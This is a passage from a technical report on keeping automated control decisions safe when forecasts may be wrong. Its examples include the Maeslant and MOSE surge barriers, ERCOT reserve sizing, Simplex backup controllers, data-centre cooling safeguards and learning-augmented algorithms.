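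Rijkswaterstaat decided it could not achieve a failure probability of one in 1,000 and relaxed the requirement to one in 100, after a study found that this would mean raising only 6 to 12 kilometres of dikes. To meet the new figure, it made repairs by staff during a closure a formal part of the procedure, although the designers had removed people to make the barrier more reliable. Managers still struggle to meet the requirement, and the agency's own reliability experts say the analysis misses important ways the barrier could fail.

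The Maeslant barrier should need to close about once every ten years, according to *Recurrence intervals for the closure of the Dutch Maeslant surge barrier* (van den Brink and de Goederen, 2017). At that frequency, a failure rate of one in ten would mean one failed closure a century, and one in 100 would mean one every thousand years. A failed closure doesn't always cause a flood, because the barrier is set to close at a water level below the one at which the dikes are expected to give way. Even so, Mooyaart calculates that failure to close accounts for over 70% of Rotterdam's flood frequency.

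Experience can't confirm these probabilities. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 100 would take about 300 storm closures in a row without a failure, or some 3,000 years. Test closures provide evidence about the machinery, but not about decisions made from a storm forecast.

### The closure of December 2023

During Storm Pia, the barrier closed automatically at the normal level for the first time since it entered service. *Stormvloedrapport SR101* (Zijderveld, Netel and colleagues, 2024), the official report on the storm, gives the times.

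| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 21 December, about 01:00 | BOS pages the team and plans to close at 20:10 |
| About 03:00 | Staff are in place |
| 12:10 | The port receives a first warning |
| 16:30 | The port receives the request to stop shipping |
| 18:30 | Signals at the barrier turn red |
| 20:10 | The gates float out |
| About 21:30 | Both gates are on the bottom |
| 22 December, about 04:00 | The gates are afloat again |
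| About 05:00 | Shipping resumes |

The team had no reason to intervene, but the decision was close, because the official forecast for Rotterdam that morning was 300 cm, exactly at the limit. That forecast was probably about right. The best evidence is from Hoek van Holland, on the seaward side of the barrier, where the forecast was 310 cm and the water reached 313 cm. The water at Rotterdam reached only 244 cm, but the barrier was holding back the sea, so that figure can't show whether the closure was necessary.

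Forecasts elsewhere on the coast that night were less accurate. At Delfzijl in the north, the forecast was 58 cm too high, within the 65 cm error that the forecasters' own standard allows. At Rotterdam, a forecast only 10 cm too low would have left the gates open. The closing level is set below the level that threatens the dikes partly to allow for such errors.

*Digitale innovatie in de waterbouw*, by Bakker, Ponsioen and Jonkman, describes a problem with relying on staff as a backup. Every closure in the barrier's first 26 years was either a test or started by staff, so the team had never watched BOS carry out a real closure on its own. Rijkswaterstaat also struggles to recruit young technicians and keep them long enough to pass on what they know. The agency has helped develop a prototype simulator that can replay past closures.

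### Venice on 8 December 2020

MOSE consists of 78 gates on the seabed at the three inlets to Venice's lagoon. In late 2020 it was still being tested, and a special commissioner and Cinzia Zincone, the head of the regional public works office, decided when to raise the gates. Zincone told the Italian news agency ANSA that September that they could do so for a tide of 130 cm or more above the local reference level (*Mose definite regole emergenza con 130 cm si alzano le barriere*). She said they would follow the forecast until six hours before the event, after which they could no longer change the plan.

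Reuters (2020) reported that the barrier needed 48 hours' notice. That may be the time needed for preparations, and the six-hour figure may apply to the final decision. Water News Europe's *Venice flooded again due to failing procedure* (2020) says that the gates are designed to rise in 30 minutes and that the longer notice is partly for shipping.

The day before the flood, a panel from three forecasting institutes predicted a tide of 120 to 130 cm at 15:10. In its bulletin, Comune di Venezia's *Convocazione del tavolo tecnico per le previsioni di marea a Venezia* (2020), the panel warned that small storm systems made the details hard to predict even at short range, and that a tide above 130 cm was possible. The panel planned to meet again at noon on 8 December, about three hours before the expected peak, which by Zincone's account was too late to change the plan. The institutes may have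 updated their own forecasts in the meantime.

The officials left the gates down. CNN reported a forecast of 125 cm and an actual tide of 138 cm. Water News Europe gives 145 cm, but it also dates the flood a day late. According to ANSA's *MOSE raised after miscalculation led to Venice floods* (2020), the authorities realised the forecast was wrong too late to raise the barrier. They raised it the next day.

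The forecast was 13 cm too low, a modest error by the Dutch standard. It did so much harm because Venice's test-phase closing level was well above the point where flooding begins. At 110 cm, 12% of the city is already under water, and at 130 cm almost half is. Rotterdam's closing level, by contrast, leaves a margin before serious flooding.

The rule also compared a single predicted level with the threshold, despite the panel's warning about uncertainty. If forecast errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 cm, a forecast of 125 cm means a 31% chance of a tide above 130 cm. By the cost-loss rule described earlier, staying open then makes sense only if closing costs at least 31% of the damage it would prevent.

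Jane Da Mosto, a campaigner for the city's preservation, blamed the barrier's managers rather than the forecasters. She argued in The Times' *Venice stricken by floods in great barrier grief* (2020) that the managers should have understood the uncertainty and kept staff on standby. Her criticism is fair, but the managers were also working under an emergency procedure that, according to Il Gazzettino (2020), allowed the gates to rise only at 130 cm.

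### A lower threshold at Venice

Six days before the flood, the officials had raised MOSE for a forecast of 130 cm. ANSA's *MOSE raised for 120 cm acqua alta in Venice* (2020) reports that the tide reached about 120 cm. Comune di Venezia's *Aggiornamento eventi mareali legati alle perturbazioni meteorologiche del periodo 2 dicembre-6 dicembre* (2020) gives the forecasting panel's readings from four gauges on the seaward side, which ranged from 124 to 132 cm. The gates stayed down on 8 December because the forecast was 5 cm below the threshold, a smaller gap than the 8 cm difference between these gauges measuring the same tide. The earlier closure may have been unnecessary under the 130 cm rule, but it kept out a tide high enough to flood part of the city.

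After the flood, Zincone announced a meeting to review the procedure and change it if necessary. According to an ANSA report carried by Espansione TV, officials in MOSE's first year always set the trigger level cautiously, based on the expected weather. That doesn't fit the 8 December decision well, so it probably describes the following months better. CNN reported a plan to lower the threshold to 110 cm once the city took over.

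The barrier's later use was consistent with that lower level. In December 2022 it held the water in the city to 82 cm while gauges at sea showed 117 to 128 cm, according to ANSA's *Maltempo Venezia si alza Mose e contiene marea a 82 cm* (2022). There was no plan to raise it the next day, when the forecast was 105 cm.

A lower threshold makes the floods from missed closures shallower, though it doesn't prevent them. Eos' *For Venice's Floodgates to Work, Better Forecasts Are Needed* gives the example of a 105 cm forecast followed by a 115 cm tide. The gates would stay down and some of the city could flood, though far less than at 138 cm.

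### The cost of closing too often

In December 2023 the Maeslant barrier stopped ships for about ten and a half hours. At Venice, cargo ships can't enter the harbour while MOSE is up. Closures also disrupt the fishing fleet at Chioggia, at the southern end of the lagoon. *La Giunta si attivi per organizzare un tavolo di confronto* (Dolfin, 2020), a motion in the regional council, called for talks with the fishermen.

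Frequent closures also wear out the barrier and can harm the environment. *A flood damage allowance framework for coastal protection with deep uncertainty* (2019) lists both among the reasons why operators often restrict closures. A closure can damage the gates shortly before another storm. Van den Brink and de Goederen estimate that about once in 150 years, the Maeslant barrier will have to close twice within a month. They find that closures become twice as frequent with every 18 cm of sea level rise.

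None of these sources gives the cost of a closure, so they can't be used to calculate the best threshold for either city. A missed closure can do much more damage than a needless one, so under the cost-loss rule a fairly low probability should be enough to justify closing.

### What the two barriers can show

The flood in Venice is weak evidence against letting people make the decision. A computer following the same 130 cm rule would also have left the gates down for a forecast of 125 cm. In Rotterdam, staff following the 3.0 metre rule would probably have closed the barrier, as BOS did. The water level set for closure and the timing of the decision explain more of the difference between the two outcomes than whether a person or a computer decided.

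If nobody decides in time, MOSE stays open, whereas BOS closes the Maeslant barrier. But people in Venice had a written warning that the tide might exceed the forecast, and they could have used it if the procedure had let them act on a probability. Software that reads only the predicted level could not have used that warning.

One successful closure and one missed closure can't show whether people or computers make fewer mistakes. The barriers protect against different seas, and MOSE was still being tested. Rotterdam's change of policy is probably better evidence because it concerns a single barrier. Its managers concluded that automatic closure needed people who could repair faults. They based this on calculated failure rates, because the barrier has closed too rarely to test the conclusion in practice.

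### When maintenance at the Maeslant barrier may start

The Maeslant barrier has a much larger record for another decision, whether workers can safely start maintenance. Work has to stop when the water reaches 170 cm, because waves can then cut off access to the gates and water can spill into the docks. Since late 2021, staff have consulted a model that estimates the chance that the water will reach that level over the next few days, but they make the final decision themselves.

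The model starts with 50 forecasts of each high tide. It treats each forecast as the centre of a bell curve, with a standard deviation of at least 10 cm that grows with the size of the storm surge and the time ahead. From each curve it calculates the chance of exceeding 170 cm, then averages the 50 results to get a probability P for that tide. For several tides in a row, the chance that at least one exceeds the limit is

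1 − (1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × … × (1 − Pₙ).

Maintenance may start if this chance is 1% or less. Six tides with a 0.2% chance each give a total chance of about 1.2%, so work could not start.

Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues ran the model on 5,802 forecasts from 2008 to 2023 and checked the water level over the following three days. The water stayed below the 170 cm limit in 4,910 cases and reached it in the other 892. A false alarm is when the model advised against work but the water stayed below the limit, and a miss is when it approved work but the water reached the limit.

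| Highest acceptable risk | False alarms | Share of safe cases | Misses | Share of unsafe cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (current rule) | 1,626 | 33.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 667 | 13.6% | 36 | 4.0% |
| 50% | 121 | 2.5% | 287 | 32.2% |

Raising the limit from 1% to 10% avoids 959 false alarms and adds 35 misses, or about 27 fewer false alarms for each extra miss. Raising it from 10% to 50% avoids only about two false alarms for each extra miss. Because the three-day periods overlap, a single calm spell can be counted as several false alarms, so the counts overstate the number of separate chances to work.

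The model's probabilities look reasonable. The water reached the limit in 3.5% of the 994 cases with a forecast risk between 1% and 10%, and in 31% of the 797 cases with a forecast risk between 10% and 50%. Most of the false alarms therefore come from the strict 1% rule rather than from overestimated risks.

Whether 10% would be acceptable depends on what happens after a miss. An alarm sounds when the water reaches 170 cm, so workers should have time to leave, and a miss may only interrupt their work. Later forecasts can also reveal a miss in time. In the worst miss under the 50% rule, the water rose 53 cm above the limit about three days after the forecast. The next day's forecast already showed the danger, so checking again each morning would have caught it.

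The yearly totals are a poor guide to the maintenance season, which currently runs from mid-April to the end of September. The model misses a larger share of unsafe cases between April and August than in the rest of the year, and with a 50% limit it missed every unsafe case in June. Rijkswaterstaat would need to check the summer figures separately before relaxing the rule.

Rising seas will make the current rule more restrictive. To simulate a 20 cm rise, which could happen by about 2042, Trace-Kleeberg and colleagues lowered the water limit from 170 to 150 cm and kept the 1% rule. False alarms rose from 1,626 to 2,250, even though fewer periods were safe.

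## Limits on the action and backup controllers

The Maeslant barrier's closing level leaves a margin for forecasts that are somewhat too low, and this margin helps even if nobody notices the error. Reserves, caps and backup controllers also limit the harm from a wrong forecast without having to identify it. They can therefore protect against faults that pass every input check, though a large enough fault can exceed what they can handle.

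### Sizing reserve from past errors

Operators usually decide how much reserve to hold based on their past forecast errors. In its draft reserve rules for 2026, ERCOT (2025), the grid operator for most of Texas, sizes the reserve that corrects small imbalances using errors in net demand forecasts from the same month of the previous two years. It takes the 95th percentile of these errors for each hour, then adds an amount for newly built wind and solar plants, because more plants mean larger errors in megawatts.

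Suppose an operator has 60 forecast errors for 18:00, one for each day in June over two years, and sorts them from lowest to highest. The 57th is 900 MW, and the last three are 1,000, 1,150 and 1,400 MW. A reserve of 900 MW would have been enough on 57 of the 60 days, or 95%. If solar capacity has since grown by 2,000 MW, and each extra 1,000 MW adds 25 MW to the typical error, the operator holds 950 MW.

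The size of the three worst errors doesn't affect this calculation. If a software fault had made the largest error 5,000 MW instead of 1,400 MW, the 57th error would still be 900 MW. A fault that has never happened isn't in the record. For example, the false solar forecasts in Australia in August 2025 caused a surplus far larger than the usual reserve.

An operator could instead hold enough reserve for the largest single fault it considers plausible. In *IMM Commentary on the 2027 AS Methodology*, McDonald and Reimers (2026) suggest such a minimum for one type of reserve in Texas, based on the largest single failure the grid must withstand. For forecasts, the operator would have to work out how many megawatts depend on one provider's software. Holding that much reserve around the clock for a rare half-hour fault would be expensive, so limiting how many plants can share a provider may be cheaper.

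### A fault in the reserve calculation

For 2026, ERCOT changed how it sizes two slower types of reserve. A program now simulates many combinations of past forecast errors and plant failures, and subtracts part of the spare capacity that the grid usually has anyway. It sets the reserve so that the grid should run low enough to trigger an emergency warning, called a Watch, only once in ten years.

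In July 2026 ERCOT announced that the program had been wrong all year. According to ERCOT's *Discrepancy from 2026 Ancillary Services Methodology* (2026), mistakes in processing past forecast errors and problems in the optimisation had made net demand look more predictable than it was. The combined requirement should have been about 3,700 MW higher in an average hour. Reserve protects against a bad forecast even if nobody notices the error, but here a software fault had set the reserve requirement too low.

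The mistake caused no reliability problems. McDonald and Reimers, who work for the state's independent market monitor, point out that there were no Watches, despite a severe winter storm and a summer peak about 6,000 MW above the old record. They conclude that ERCOT's model greatly overstates the risk.

This is good evidence that Texas had more spare capacity than the model assumed, but weaker evidence that the grid could safely do without the missing 3,700 MW. ERCOT says it bought more of one reserve in real time than planned because the price was low, so the actual gap was smaller. New batteries also added spare capacity. Less than eight months of operation can't show how the grid would cope with an event expected once in ten years.

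The monitor also objects to the cost. In its comments on the 2026 rules, it calculated that ERCOT's proposal would buy 133% more reserve than Texas needed to limit load shedding to once in ten years (IMM, 2025). McDonald and Reimers add that too much reserve holds down the high prices that attract new power plants, and leads ERCOT to order more plants to start.

Part of the disagreement is about which forecast errors to count. ERCOT uses errors from forecasts made up to six hours ahead, while the monitor prefers forecasts made one hour ahead, which have smaller errors. One hour makes sense if batteries and fast-starting plants can cover the shortfall, but it would be too short for a grid that relies on slow-starting plants like Pelican Point.

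### Caps on the size and speed of an action

A cap limits what an instruction can do, whatever forecast led to it. Suppose software can disconnect customers, as in Gartner's prediction, but can cut only 100 MW of demand every five minutes. A misplaced decimal makes it try to cut 1,000 MW when there is no shortage. If staff stop the software within ten minutes, it will have cut at most 200 MW.

Suppose the grid really is 500 MW short. The software cuts 100 MW immediately and another 100 MW every five minutes, so it takes 20 minutes to close the gap. The grid is short by 400 MW for the first five minutes, then by 300, 200 and 100 MW for five minutes each. Reserve has to supply the missing energy, about 83 megawatt-hours, or the frequency will keep falling.

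A cap on speed only delays a wrong action. If nobody intervened, the software in the first case would still cut the full 1,000 MW within 45 minutes. The right limit therefore depends on how quickly someone can stop a wrong action. If stopping it takes time T, and the operator can tolerate a wrong action of size H, the limit should be about H / T. Here, a tolerance of 200 MW and a stopping time of ten minutes give a limit of 20 MW a minute. An operator who could detect and stop a wrong action in five minutes could allow twice that speed, which would halve the delay to correct actions.

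*From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooling system for hotels in which a learning controller sets the chilled-water valves every five minutes. Each valve can move by at most 10 percentage points per cycle, so going from fully closed to fully open takes at least ten cycles. The software measures each move from the valve's last commanded position, even if another controller gave that command, so a change of controller can't cause a sudden jump.

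The limit is the same in both directions, although errors in one direction may do more harm. If overheating a room is worse than wasting some cooling, the valve should be able to open faster than it closes.

Ali and colleagues also limit how much one bad reading can change their temperature forecaster, which learns from new data in every cycle. When they replayed recorded hotel data through the working software, the forecasts settled again within one to nine cycles after three sudden jumps of 3.3 to 5.1 °C that looked false. A sensor that reads slightly too high for weeks could still skew the forecasts, because the small changes would add up.

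The valve controller has not yet controlled a real valve. Since September 2026 it has run in "shadow" mode on 104 units at one hotel, recording its recommendations while the existing system controls the valves. It doesn't yet use the temperature forecasts either. The trial can test whether the software runs reliably, but not how the valve limit affects comfort or energy use.

### Limiting actions and limiting results

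A controller decides how far to open a valve, so software can guarantee that the valve stays within a set range. A room's temperature an hour later also depends on the weather and the people inside, so software can't guarantee it in the same way and needs a prediction to enforce a limit on it.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes live tests from 2022 in which a learning controller ran the cooling of two commercial buildings. The controller added a safety margin to its predicted sensor readings and rejected actions that might break a limit. If no safe action remained, the building's existing controller took over. The margin works only if the prediction model is right.

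Some learning controllers receive a penalty in training when they break a limit. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that this can't guarantee safety at every step. A stricter method, *projection*, replaces a forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. If a fan may run at up to 80% and the controller outputs 95%, the fan runs at 80%. However, when the permitted range comes from a model of the building, the model's errors carry over into that range. *Q-DASC* (2026), a paper on such safety filters, says that building models are typically wrong under some local conditions.

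### The Simplex design

A cap applies all the time, but a backup controller can leave the main one free until danger is near. The best-known version is the *Simplex* design, which engineers had developed about 20 years before *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). It combines an advanced controller, which performs well but is too complex to verify, with a simple controller that engineers have tested thoroughly. At each step:

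1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. A monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after that action.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.
4. Once the system has settled, the monitor can return control to the advanced controller.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an aircraft system that prevents crashes into the ground. Its backup is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

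The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while the system is still *recoverable*, meaning that the simple controller can keep it within its limits from then on. Suppose a data hall must not exceed 27 °C, and the simple controller turns the cooling to full. The temperature can rise by another 1 °C before the equipment responds, so the simple controller must take over at 26 °C or below.

The monitor checks every five minutes, and the temperature can rise by at most 0.2 °C a minute, or 1 °C between checks. To be safe, the monitor has to switch as soon as it measures more than 25 °C. In general, it switches when

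T + r × Δt > T_max − h,

where T is the measured temperature, r the fastest possible rise, Δt the time between checks, T_max the limit and h the further rise after the switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the same approach for any kind of system: shrink the recoverable region by the furthest the system could move in one step.

The advanced controller can't operate between 25 and 27 °C, even when its forecast is right and running warmer would save energy. Checking every minute would raise the switching point to 25.8 °C.

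Returning control from the backup controller too early can make the system alternate between controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) therefore makes the monitor wait for a minimum time so that the system can settle. If the switch to the backup was unnecessary, this wait also keeps the backup in control for longer than needed.

The protection depends on how well the operator knows what the backup can do, a limitation that *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) also stresses. If one cooling unit is out for maintenance, the temperature might rise by 2 °C after the switch instead of 1 °C. The hall could then reach 28 °C even though the monitor had followed its rule exactly.

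*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify the backup controller in advance. A monitor checks the backup's commands while the system runs, and the paper proves that this is safe. An operator could then use a more capable backup, but would rely more on the checks during operation.

### When the monitor uses the same forecast

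The temperature rule above assumes the fastest possible rise, so it doesn't need a forecast. It is also cautious, because temperatures seldom rise that fast. A monitor can instead predict the next state from the advanced controller's proposed action, as in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture*. This gives the advanced controller more freedom, but the monitor can make the same mistake as the controller.

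Suppose the data hall is at 25.8 °C and a faulty forecast indicates that the computing work is about to stop. The advanced controller reduces the cooling. The monitor uses the same forecast, predicts 25.3 °C at the next check and does not switch to the simple controller. But the work continues, and five minutes later the hall is at 26.8 °C. The simple controller then takes over, but the temperature still climbs to 27.8 °C, above the limit. A monitor that used the measured temperature and the fastest possible rise would have switched before the hall reached 25.8 °C.

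A fault in a shared sensor can prevent the switch to the backup controller. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a basic design in which both controllers receive the same sensor data. If the monitor relies on the same thermometer as the controllers and it is stuck at 24 °C, the monitor will never switch. A separate thermometer for the monitor would help, though it could also fail and cause unnecessary switches.

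Slow backups make it harder to do without a forecast. A monitor can switch on a cooling fan when it measures a high temperature, but one that relied on the Pelican Point power plant would have had to decide four hours before the shortage, when current measurements alone were little help in predicting conditions that evening. Simplex therefore suits batteries, valves and fans better than power plants that take hours to start.

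### Faults injected on a cloud server

In *SOL*, Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) tested several safeguards by deliberately causing faults on a real machine. SOL is a framework for small learning programs that manage servers in Microsoft's cloud. One program predicts whether the current work would benefit from a faster processor speed, which uses more electricity. Another lends out idle processor cores, and a third moves less-used data to slower memory.

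SOL uses three separate checks. The data check rejects impossible readings. The model check compares predictions with results and substitutes a cautious default if the model performs badly. The action check works independently of the model and monitors for harm to the server's work, such as long waits for a processor. If it detects any, it halts the program's normal actions and starts a repair, such as returning borrowed cores.

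Predictions also expire. The part of the program that acts on them runs separately from the model, so it can still act when the model is stuck. If the speed-setting program gets no valid prediction for five seconds, it returns the processor to normal speed.

| Program | Fault or difficulty | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor speed | 5% of readings outside the possible range | 17% lower performance | No loss |
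| Processor speed | Model always chooses the highest speed | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Processor speed | Predictions stop for 30 seconds as work ends | 36% more power | 3% more power |
| Idle cores | Misleading readings when all cores are busy | Slowest responses up to 40% slower | Well under 10% slower |
| Memory | Pattern of work keeps changing | Target met 66% of the time | Target met 90% of the time |

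The memory test shows why one check isn't enough. With only the action check, the program usually recovered quickly after missing its target, but needed several minutes when the model stayed inaccurate. The model check avoided that episode by switching to cautious defaults beforehand.

These results are strong for the faults that Wang and colleagues chose, but some of those faults were easy to recognise. A range check can reject an impossible reading, but not the false zeros in Australia, which were within the permitted range. An action check might have caught the zeros, but only after some harm had occurred, because it detects harm rather than errors in the forecast.

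The tests also used only one server, on the grounds that the programs on different servers work independently. But a faulty software update could affect thousands of servers at once, and the experiment doesn't show how a whole data centre would respond if those servers all switched to their defaults together.

The safeguards also have drawbacks. When the core-lending program switches to its default, it lends out fewer cores. The broken speed model did little harm on a task that always benefits from a faster processor, so stopping the model during that task would have slowed useful work.

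### Automated cooling since 2018

Google's data centres provide an early example of these safeguards in daily use. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which staff checked and applied. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that staff found this too much work, so the companies let the software control the cooling directly. Every five minutes, the software read thousands of sensors, predicted how different actions would affect energy use and temperature, and chose the most efficient action that met the safety limits.

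Gamble and Gao list eight safeguards. The software discarded actions when it had low confidence in them. It checked the rest against limits set by the staff, and the local control system then checked them against its own. The cloud software and the data centre stayed in constant contact. If continuous monitoring showed that the AI had broken a limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state, with a gradual transfer to avoid sudden changes. Ordinary control rules served as a backup, and staff could take over at any time.

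The second check takes place on site, so it could still reject an action that broke a temperature limit even if a bad update had removed that limit in the cloud. Both checks could fail together if they relied on the same faulty sensor.

The companies also kept the AI within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, accepting smaller savings as a result. Even so, cooling efficiency was 12% better than the historical level when automatic control began, and about 30% better nine months later. These figures come from ordinary operation. Gamble and Gao report no deliberate fault tests and don't say how often the backup took over, so the savings don't show how well the safeguards worked.

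Later work on cooling has produced more evidence of savings than of protection against faults. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14% to 21% from a learned controller that another team ran in a working data centre. It also notes that Google's earlier claim that its 2016 recommendations cut cooling energy by 40% was criticised because nobody outside the company could review or reproduce it.

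*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes software that tries out each action in a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the data centre. If the action looks unsafe, the software replaces it with the nearest safe one. In tests, which were run in the twin and not in the real building, the best controller saved 4.09% of the energy and always kept the air entering the computers between 18 and 27 °C. The twin matched past measurements with average errors of 0.5% to 2.9%. But because the same twin was used to check the actions and to produce the results, the tests could have missed a mistake in it.

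Simulations of homes have a similar weakness. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) certified a safety margin of about 2 °C, but only for disturbances within assumed bounds. A failed heater or a window left open in winter could exceed those bounds.

*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which a learning controller ran the heating in an occupied house in Indiana for a month. The controller could change only the thermostat's target temperature, while the heat pump's own controls ran the equipment. It used about 21% less energy than a constant setting, with a wide margin of error (3% to 38%). Part of the saving came from keeping the house colder, and after adjusting for indoor temperature, the saving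 was about 8%.

The controller's model also learned that sunshine cooled the house, which is impossible. The heating still worked reasonably well, perhaps partly because the model could only change the thermostat setting. But the occupants complained of discomfort three times. The last two times, both the setting and the room were at 18 °C, the temperature they had said they preferred at that hour, so a minimum of 18 °C would not have prevented those complaints.

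## What can be guaranteed when a forecast may be wrong by any amount

A backup controller can keep equipment within safe limits, but it doesn't cap the cost of a bad forecast. *Learning-augmented algorithms* are decision rules that use a forecast but have a proven limit on cost, however wrong the forecast is. Unlike conformal intervals, they don't require future errors to resemble past ones. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such rules for problems ranging from data storage to market design.

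### Consistency and robustness

Researchers judge these rules by comparing their cost with that of the best possible plan, the one an operator would choose if the future were known. *Consistency* is the highest this ratio can be when the forecast is right. *Robustness* is the highest it can be when the forecast may be wrong by any amount. If ALG is the cost of following the rule and OPT is the cost of the best plan, then

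consistency = the largest ALG / OPT over all cases with a correct forecast

robustness = the largest ALG / OPT over all cases and all forecasts.

Lower values are better for both consistency and robustness, and 1 is perfect. A rule with a consistency of 1.5 and a robustness of 3 costs at most 1.5 times as much as the best plan if the forecast is right, and at most 3 times as much if it is wrong.

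### Hiring or buying backup power

Suppose a water company loses its grid connection and doesn't know how long the repair will take. It can hire a generator for €1,000 a day or buy one for €10,000. With hindsight, the best plan is to hire if the repair takes less than ten days and to buy on the first day if it takes longer.

If the company trusts the forecast completely, it buys at once when the forecast is ten days or more and otherwise keeps hiring. This gives a perfect consistency of 1 but no limit on robustness. If the forecast is five days and the repair takes 100, the company pays 100 instead of 10. If it ignores the forecast, hires for nine days and buys on day 10, it never pays more than 19, or 1.9 times the best cost.

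*Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; a corrected version of a 2018 paper) gives a rule between these extremes. The rule uses a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1, where a lower λ means more trust in the forecast. For a purchase price of b, the company buys at the start of day λb if the forecast is at least b days, and at the start of day b/λ if it is shorter. With b = 10 and λ = 0.5, the company buys on day 5 after a long forecast and on day 20 after a short one.

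| Forecast | Actual need | Best plan | Trust the forecast | λ = 0.5 | Ignore the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days or more | 30 days | 10 | 10 | 14 | 19 |
| 10 days or more | 5 days | 5 | 10 | 14 | 5 |
| Under 10 days | 5 days | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Under 10 days | 100 days | 10 | 100 | 29 | 19 |

After a long forecast, the company hires for four days and then buys, which costs 14. If the forecast is right, that is 1.4 times the cost of the best plan. The worst outcome is a repair that finishes on day 5, just after the purchase, when the best plan would have cost 5. The ratio is then 2.8. A correct short forecast costs nothing extra. If a short forecast is wrong and the need lasts 20 days or more, the company pays for 19 days of hire and then the generator. The total is 29, or 2.9 times the cost of the best plan.

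The general bounds are 1 + λ for consistency and 1 + 1/λ for robustness, which are 1.5 and 3 here, where λ = 0.5. The ratios in the example are slightly lower because the company buys at the start of the day and avoids paying that day's hire.

The protected rule limits the worst ratio but sometimes makes a smaller forecast error more expensive. When the need lasts five days instead of ten or more, the rule costs 14, while trusting the forecast completely costs 10.

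*Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025) notes that a rule has a robustness of r exactly when it buys between b/(r − 1) and b(r − 1). For r = 3 and b = 10, that means between day 5 and day 20. The forecast can move the purchase only within this range, because a company that buys earlier may have almost no use for the generator, and one that buys later may already have spent too much on hire.

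Small forecast errors do less harm than the robustness bound allows. Kumar and colleagues prove that with λ = 0.5, the ratio is also at most 1.5 + 2 × (forecast error / best cost). If the forecast is 12 days but the need lasts nine, this limit is about 2.2, and the actual ratio is 14/9, or about 1.6.

In a simulation, the purchase price equalled 100 days' hire and the need lasted from 1 to 400 days. On average, the λ = 0.5 rule beat the best rules that used no forecast, even when the forecast errors had a standard deviation of up to 200 days. The errors were centred on zero, so the test gives little evidence about how the rule performs when forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

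### Why protection costs some of the benefit

Changing λ improves one guarantee at the expense of the other.

| λ | Buy after a long forecast | Buy after a short forecast | Consistency bound | Robustness bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Day 2 | Day 50 | 1.2 | 6 |
| 0.5 | Day 5 | Day 20 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.8 | Day 8 | Day 13 | 1.8 | 2.25 |
| 1 | Day 10 | Day 10 | 2 | 2 |

*Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (Wei and Zhang, 2020) shows that no rule can avoid this trade-off unless it chooses the purchase day at random. The proof compares two futures that look the same until the company buys.

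Suppose the forecast is for a long repair and the company plans to buy on day t. If the forecast is right, the company pays t − 1 for hire and 10 for the generator. To keep that total within 1.5 times the best cost of 10, it must buy by day 6. But the repair might finish on day t, when the best plan would have cost t. If t is 6, the company has paid 15 instead of 6, a ratio of 2.5, and buying earlier raises the ratio. A rule with a consistency of 1.5 therefore can't have a robustness below 2.5. As the purchase price rises relative to the daily hire, this limit approaches 3.

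Choosing the purchase day at random gives a better trade-off, because no single finishing date is then the worst for every possible choice. For an expensive generator, a robustness of 3 then allows a consistency of about 1.22 instead of 1.5. Wei and Zhang prove that this trade-off is the best possible. These figures are averages over the random choice, so a company that buys one generator could do worse.

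The same trade-off appears in other problems. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for Online Vertex Cover* (2026) proves it for choosing points in a network so that every link touches at least one of them. But how much performance must be given up for protection varies. Wei and Zhang show that when one processor runs two jobs of unknown length, fully trusting the forecast at most doubles the total completion time.

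### Improving the rule for particular forecasts

After a short forecast, the λ = 0.5 rule waits too long to buy. If the company bought on day 10 instead of day 20, it would pay the same when the forecast was right, because the need would end before day 10. When the forecast was wrong, it would pay at most 19 instead of 29. The usual measures don't show this improvement because they reflect only the worst case over all forecasts, and a long forecast can still lead to a ratio of nearly 3.

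Li, Christianson and Li (2025), in *Prediction-Specific Design of Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, call most existing methods "overly conservative" for this reason. They design rules with the best possible trade-off for each individual forecast. For the hire-or-buy problem, their rule reduces the product of the two ratios for a given forecast by a factor of up to (1 + 1/λ)/2, which is 1.5 at λ = 0.5. They tested their rules on records from computer power management, where an idle device can stay on or switch off and incur a penalty for restarting. The new rules did significantly better for most of the forecast ranges tested.

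### When each decision affects the next

A company buys a generator once, but a battery controller acts every few minutes, and each action changes what it can do next. *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2021) extended the theory to such systems. The paper's controller responds to the current state and adds a correction for the forecast disturbances. This correction is multiplied by λ, where λ = 1 means full trust in the forecast, the reverse of its meaning in the hire-or-buy rule.

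Apart from a constant factor, the bound on the extra cost has the form

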